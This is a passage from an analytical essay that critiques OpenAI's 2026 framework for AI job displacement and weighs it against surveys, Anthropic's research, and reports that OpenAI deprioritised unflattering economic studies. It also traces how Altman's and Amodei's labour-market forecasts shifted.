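The US report describes its method as in the spirit of *GPT as a measurement tool*, by Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer, which compared GPT with human annotators on more than 1,000 tasks and found it about as accurate. Those tasks involved classifying or rating text, such as how strongly a speech favours innovation. GPT can find the evidence for that rating in the speech itself, but a list of a bookkeeper's duties doesn't show how many small firms would hire one if the price fell by a tenth.

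Economists can check an elasticity against real purchases, and OpenAI offers a few comparisons. A study of Wisconsin teachers it cites found an elasticity of 0.72, while GPT-5.4's estimates for teachers run from 0.3 to 0.45. OpenAI calls its estimates largely consistent with the literature, but those for teachers are about half the published figure. Both figures are below 1, but for an occupation close to 1, an error of that size could change the prediction from shrinking to growing.

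*Generative Augmented Inference of LLM-generated Data for Market Research* (2026) tests more directly whether a language model can predict what people buy. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, predicted that shoppers would accept 30% of the purchases offered to them at given prices, but they accepted 44%. GPT-5.4 is a much stronger model, and a forecaster can misjudge the level of demand but still correctly predict how it responds to price. Even so, the result is a reason to want market data before relying on GPT-5.4's estimates. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) said in October 2025 that nobody yet knew which jobs would see growing demand, and GPT-5.4's estimates have not settled that question.

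Another gap, which the European report acknowledges, is that nobody separately observed how much of a productivity gain reaches customers as a lower price. In the law firm example, changing that share alone moved the break-even elasticity from 1 to 2.4. Richmond also warned that AI could eventually make some work so cheap and abundant that demand could not keep up.

Some of the framework's stated limitations suggest there could be more jobs than it implies. It may overstate how much AI replaces workers, because automating part of a job can make the rest more valuable. It also only partly accounts for better quality and faster service, which could attract customers even without a price cut.

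### What ChatGPT use can confirm

OpenAI reports that ChatGPT use is about three times as high in jobs at higher automation risk as in jobs facing less immediate pressure, and treats this as validation of the framework. But use is almost as high in the jobs that Richmond expected to grow (22.7% of work time) as in those at higher automation risk (23.8%). The usage data therefore cannot be used to distinguish jobs that will shrink from jobs that will expand, which is the distinction the framework adds to older exposure scores. Use also mostly follows capability, at between 22% and 31% of what AI could affect in every group.

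Axios reported that workers in the riskiest jobs were using AI for three times as many of their tasks, but OpenAI does not know what jobs its users have. Richmond assigned conversations to occupations by their content, so a novelist who asks for help correcting a chapter may count towards proofreading.

For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 5,000 Americans in each of four waves, asking those with jobs what their occupation was and which of its main tasks they used AI for. Deming, whose research Chatterji cited on the podcast, is a co-author. They compared the answers with chat logs from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and no two of the four sources had a correlation above 0.4. More than 15% of the OpenAI chats fell under editing written material, but the occupations that list this as a task employ only 2.4% of workers, because most people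 who edit do it as part of some other job.

The survey also found that clerical and administrative workers use AI less than their exposure scores predict. OpenAI's framework places jobs of this kind at highest risk, but the high use it reports for them may partly come from people in other occupations doing office chores. Chin and Richmond had better data for their July 2026 study, because users of ChatGPT's business accounts had stated their roles. Only 21.8% of these users' work messages concerned tasks specific to their own occupation. Most of the rest concerned generic tasks, such as writing emails.

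The framework's usage data also stop at the end of 2025 and leave out company accounts, where a firm would be more likely to automate a whole process. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026), from November, looks at employers. Firms more exposed to AI agents had slower growth in job postings in all five broad occupation groups. If cheaper work were already creating many new jobs at these firms, the increase might have appeared in at least one group, although postings are not employment and each group mixes many occupations.

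### One score for every age

The framework scores each occupation on exposure, human necessity and demand. A 23-year-old developer and a 50-year-old developer get the same result, so it cannot show the age gap that the Stanford economists found in payroll records. An occupation's total employment can hide a steep fall among its youngest workers, as it did for software developers.

The need for a human may also protect senior staff especially. A law firm needs a licensed lawyer to take responsibility for a contract, but it does not necessarily need a trainee to write the first draft. In OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026), a discussion with Chatterji and Richmond, the UCLA finance professor Gregor Schubert said AI works "middle to middle rather than end to end", leaving people to set up the task and check the result. He had spoken to the head of a Korean bank who was hiring more people with subject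 expertise to do this. Such experts complement AI in the sense Chatterji meant, but new graduates have the least expertise to offer.

The full US report has no breakdown by age or seniority. But in its shorter summary, OpenAI acknowledges that some changes may appear first in hiring and "entry-level opportunities" rather than in layoffs. It also asks whether entry-level roles in reorganised jobs will still give people a chance to learn.

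Richmond compared the groups' unemployment rates and found that, between early 2024 and early 2026, unemployment rose by 0.6 percentage points in jobs with less immediate change and by 0.3 points in each of the other three groups. This is some evidence against mass layoffs in exposed work, but the identical rises in the other three groups do not support the distinction between jobs at risk and jobs that grow. The comparison also provides very little evidence about first jobs, because OpenAI assigned unemployed people to their last occupation, so graduates who have never had a job are not in any of the four groups.

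## The charge of advocacy and the changing forecasts

In December 2025, four months before OpenAI published its jobs framework, WIRED reported that the company had grown reluctant to release research on the economic harm AI might cause. WIRED relied on four unnamed sources, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*. At least two members of the economics team had left, including Tom Cunningham in September 2025. His farewell message described a tension between serious research and working as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025).

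WIRED also reported that Chatterji answers to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* describes Lehane as an expert in damage control who worked for Bill Clinton and later for Airbnb and Coinbase. If the report is right, the executive in charge of OpenAI's political messaging also oversees its research on whether people lose their jobs to AI.

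### What is documented

After Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, sent staff a Slack message, which WIRED saw and quoted. Kwon wrote that he was not against talking about hard subjects, but argued that because OpenAI puts AI into the world, people expect it to "take agency for the outcomes", which means building solutions as well as studying problems. An OpenAI spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, told WIRED that the company had widened its economic research since hiring Chatterji. That may well be true, but it doesn't rule out the team holding back some of its findings.

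METR's profile page *Tom Cunningham* shows that Cunningham now works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and lists research he co-authored at OpenAI on how people use ChatGPT. His "advocacy arm" remark is less certain than Kwon's message, because WIRED attributed it to its sources. The claim that OpenAI held back unfavourable work and the account of the second departure both come from unnamed people. Neither Cunningham nor Chatterji appears to have discussed the charge in public since.

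Miles Brundage made a related complaint under his own name in October 2024, writing that outside scrutiny of OpenAI had made it hard for him to publish on "all the topics" he cared about. Chatterji had only just arrived, so his management cannot have been the cause. Fortune (2024) described an earlier dispute in which Altman rebuked a board member, Helen Toner, for co-authoring a paper that implicitly criticised the company.

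### The studies OpenAI reportedly set aside

Citing several unnamed sources, the journalist Jasmine Sun (2026) wrote in *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?*, a New York Times essay of 30 April 2026, that Lehane and his team "appeared to deprioritize" research that could produce unflattering results. This research included studies of AI's environmental impact, the gender gap and the urban-rural divide in ChatGPT use, how ChatGPT guides people's career decisions, and the long-run economy. One employee recalled Lehane saying that OpenAI would not release anything about a problem until it had a solution.

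Lehane responded on the record, telling Sun that he wanted economists who would help make good policy, or "applied physics, not theoretical physics". That is a reasonable objection to long-run forecasting, which is speculative. It does not explain why OpenAI would drop a study of who uses ChatGPT, or of what ChatGPT tells a 20-year-old who asks which career to choose, since both are clearly applied research.

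None of these projects measured hiring or layoffs, so Sun's account, even if accurate in every detail, does not show that OpenAI hid evidence of lost entry-level jobs. The long-run forecasting matters most to the dispute with Amodei, because OpenAI had answered his prediction mainly by citing present conditions and historical analogies.

Some critics have gone further than the reporting. In the newsletter essay *AI Politics 13*, Saunders wrote that Lehane "killed or sidelined" the studies, and inferred that OpenAI had produced internal forecasts and chosen not to publish them. Sun did not report that any of the projects had produced results. Dropping a study before it has findings differs from withholding them, though both leave the public less informed.

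OpenAI's April 2026 framework put 18% of American jobs at higher risk of automation, which rules out the crudest version of the charge, that its economists were forbidden to publish bad news. But OpenAI posted the framework under the heading "Global Affairs", in the same month as a white paper proposing a 32-hour week and a public wealth fund. This fits Lehane's reported rule, which would allow publishing a problem alongside proposed solutions.

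OpenAI's economics team listed layoffs and disruption among its subjects in a later post, *The "How" and "Why"*, and promised to "measure and inform, but not overclaim". The team did not say who approves a paper for release. OpenAI also brings in university economists part-time to lead their own projects, which is a safeguard if they can publish without the company's permission.

Saunders compared the situation to the decades when drug companies did not publish failed clinical trials. One remedy would be for OpenAI to list each study publicly when it began, so that outsiders could see which ones were never published.

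### What Anthropic's economist found

OpenAI has a commercial interest in a calm reading of the labour market, which is a reason to check that reading against other people's work. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, provided one such check in a long essay on X in July 2026. He reported that unemployment stood at 4.2% in June and that there were about as many job openings as unemployed people. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar...* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes McCrory's most direct test, which compared workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate with workers in less exposed jobs. He found that unemployment had not worsened among the more exposed workers relative to the less exposed.

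He attributed this to AI being better at some tasks than others. No occupation in the Labor Department's database consists entirely of tasks that Claude handles, and people who know a subject well get better results from Claude and recover better from its mistakes. He did not expect AI to noticeably raise unemployment within a year, but said this could change if AI began to automate innovation itself.

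McCrory contradicted the impression his own chief executive had given for a year, so he is harder to dismiss as a spokesman. But Anthropic also sells AI to employers, and low unemployment is as convenient for it as for OpenAI. The Stanford and Yale researchers, who reached similar conclusions about the whole economy, are more credible sources.

All of this supports Chatterji's reading of current totals. It does not show whether OpenAI withheld unfavourable findings, because a company can publish only accurate results and still mislead people by omitting others.

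McCrory's essay shows that a company economist can discuss bad news. He noted that hiring of young workers in highly exposed jobs had softened over the past year, which was consistent with the Stanford study. OpenAI's team has not directly answered that study. Anthropic has published other awkward results, including an experiment in which junior engineers who relied on AI coding agents finished little faster and understood their work less. Saunders gives Anthropic credit for this but adds that publishing bad results is also part of its brand.

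### What Altman said he got wrong

In May 2026 Altman told the head of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia that he had been "pretty wrong" about AI's economic effects and had expected more entry-level white-collar jobs to be gone by then. In *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs...*, Rogelberg (2026) called this a reversal of Altman's warnings in June 2025 that entry-level roles were at serious risk.

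Altman's statements that June were more mixed. Early in the month, he said that AI could already do the tasks of an entry-level employee, according to Fortune (2025). *Sam Altman Reveals How Superintelligence Will Transform the 2030s* (Jackson, 2025) describes an essay he published that month, which predicted that "whole classes of jobs" would disappear. On his brother's podcast, he said that many jobs would go but that people would always find new things to do. At Hard Fork Live, he rejected Amodei's timetable and said entry-level workers would do best.

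The expectation Altman described in 2026 was gloomier than the one he gave the Hard Fork audience. He may have been more worried in June 2025 than he let on, become more worried afterwards, or misremembered. In remarks Fortune (2026) reported in March 2026, he expected "a painful adjustment" over the next few years, though he called himself "not a long-term jobs doomer". If he hid his worry in 2025, that would damage OpenAI's 2025 answer more than anything in the WIRED report, but his public statements don't settle whether he did.

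Altman changed his mind partly because of personal experience. He had tried letting AI answer his Slack messages and email, then went back to writing the replies himself because, he said, people care about dealing with other people. This is weak evidence about junior jobs, since colleagues want to hear from the chief executive himself but few clients care who formatted a spreadsheet. Events up to May 2026 also could not refute a prediction about the 2030s, and Altman acknowledged this, saying of the risk to jobs that "it still may" happen.

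### How Amodei's message changed

Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" and warned of a lasting underclass of people with no work or very low pay. The same month, his company, Anthropic, published a study of two million conversations with Claude that reached a much milder conclusion. According to Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026), the study found that AI was changing how people work rather than whether they work.

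On 5 May 2026, on stage with JPMorgan's Jamie Dimon, Amodei cited the Jevons paradox, the argument Lightcap had used for legal services. If AI automates 90% of a job, he said, people do the other 10%, which expands to fill their time and makes them about ten times as productive. He also mentioned Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a process that isn't sped up limits the speed of the whole. The factor of ten follows from this rule, because if a tenth of the work still takes as long as before, the whole job can go at most ten times faster.

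This sounds like a retreat from his forecast, but it need not be one. If each worker produces ten times as much, employment stays level only when customers buy ten times as much. Using the same formula as in the law firm example, with the whole saving passed on in lower prices,

employment afterwards = employment before × 0.1 × 10^e

At an elasticity of 0.7, about the median in OpenAI's estimates for Europe, a 90% price cut leads customers to buy five times as much, and employment falls by half. This is only an illustration, because an elasticity estimated for small price cuts may not hold for such a large one. But Amodei's optimistic account of productivity and his forecast that half of entry-level office jobs will disappear could both be right.

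But he also warned that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies, and that straining an economy more than usual can cause "this big disruption". Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* that the Jevons effect depends on workers having time to retrain and employers having time to expand.

Later that month, at a Vatican conference on AI ethics, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah said there was "a real possibility" that AI would displace human labour on a very large scale. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* contrasted this with Altman's remarks from the same week. In June, Amodei sounded alarmed again. He argued that lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology" and called for wage insurance and a universal basic income.

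By September Anthropic had moved from a single prediction to a model of three possible economic futures. It did not say which was most likely, as Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) reported. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* lets readers enter their own assumptions about AI's abilities and see the resulting economy. The model makes those assumptions easier to debate than Amodei's figure of "half" alone did, but it gives no probabilities, so it cannot turn out to be wrong.

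### Who gains from each message

Rogelberg reported in May 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public that year, each at an estimated value of $1 trillion. Critics have suggested other motives for the softer tone. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, quoted in TIME's *Sam Altman Says AI 'Jobs Apocalypse' He Once Predicted Probably Won't Happen*, suggested that Altman was responding to polls showing that Americans dislike AI. Lichtenberg wondered whether Amodei had seen new evidence or found optimism more useful while Anthropic was suing the Pentagon and facing regulators.

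Other critics have used the same argument against the alarming message. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win regulation that would favour it. If a company can benefit from either frightening or reassuring people, nobody can tell from its self-interest which forecast is right. Altman defended his earlier warnings by saying that he had seen a real risk and thought people should talk about it.

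The companies' interests are a better guide to what they will build. After Sun's essay appeared, Altman posted a thread in favour of AI that augments workers instead of replacing them. Sun replied in *notes on AI, labor, and China* that this is not OpenAI's decision. The same image generator can help a senior designer try out ideas and remove the firm's need for a junior one, and the employer decides how to respond. She also argued that the companies are under heavy financial pressure to build agents, whatever they say about tools.

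Political spending is more reliable evidence of intentions than a change of tone. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helps fund a political group that has spent over $2 million on advertisements against Alex Bores, a New York congressional candidate. Bores wants to tax AI to fund direct payments to Americans, but he also introduced safety rules for AI developers, and the group may really oppose him because of those rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that backs him. When Sun asked OpenAI which laws it supported to carry out its own proposals, a spokesperson named none but said the company had discussed a public wealth fund with Congress and the Trump administration.

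The companies' statements may also affect hiring directly. Zoë Hitzig, a former OpenAI economist, told Sun that when some chief executives say they are cutting jobs because of AI, others feel they have to do the same, perhaps sooner than efficiency would justify. Sophia Velastegui, Microsoft's former chief AI officer, told Axios that AI has become a convenient explanation for any cut, and that some firms cut staff to pay for AI. An employer's statement that AI caused a layoff is therefore weak evidence that AI can do the work.
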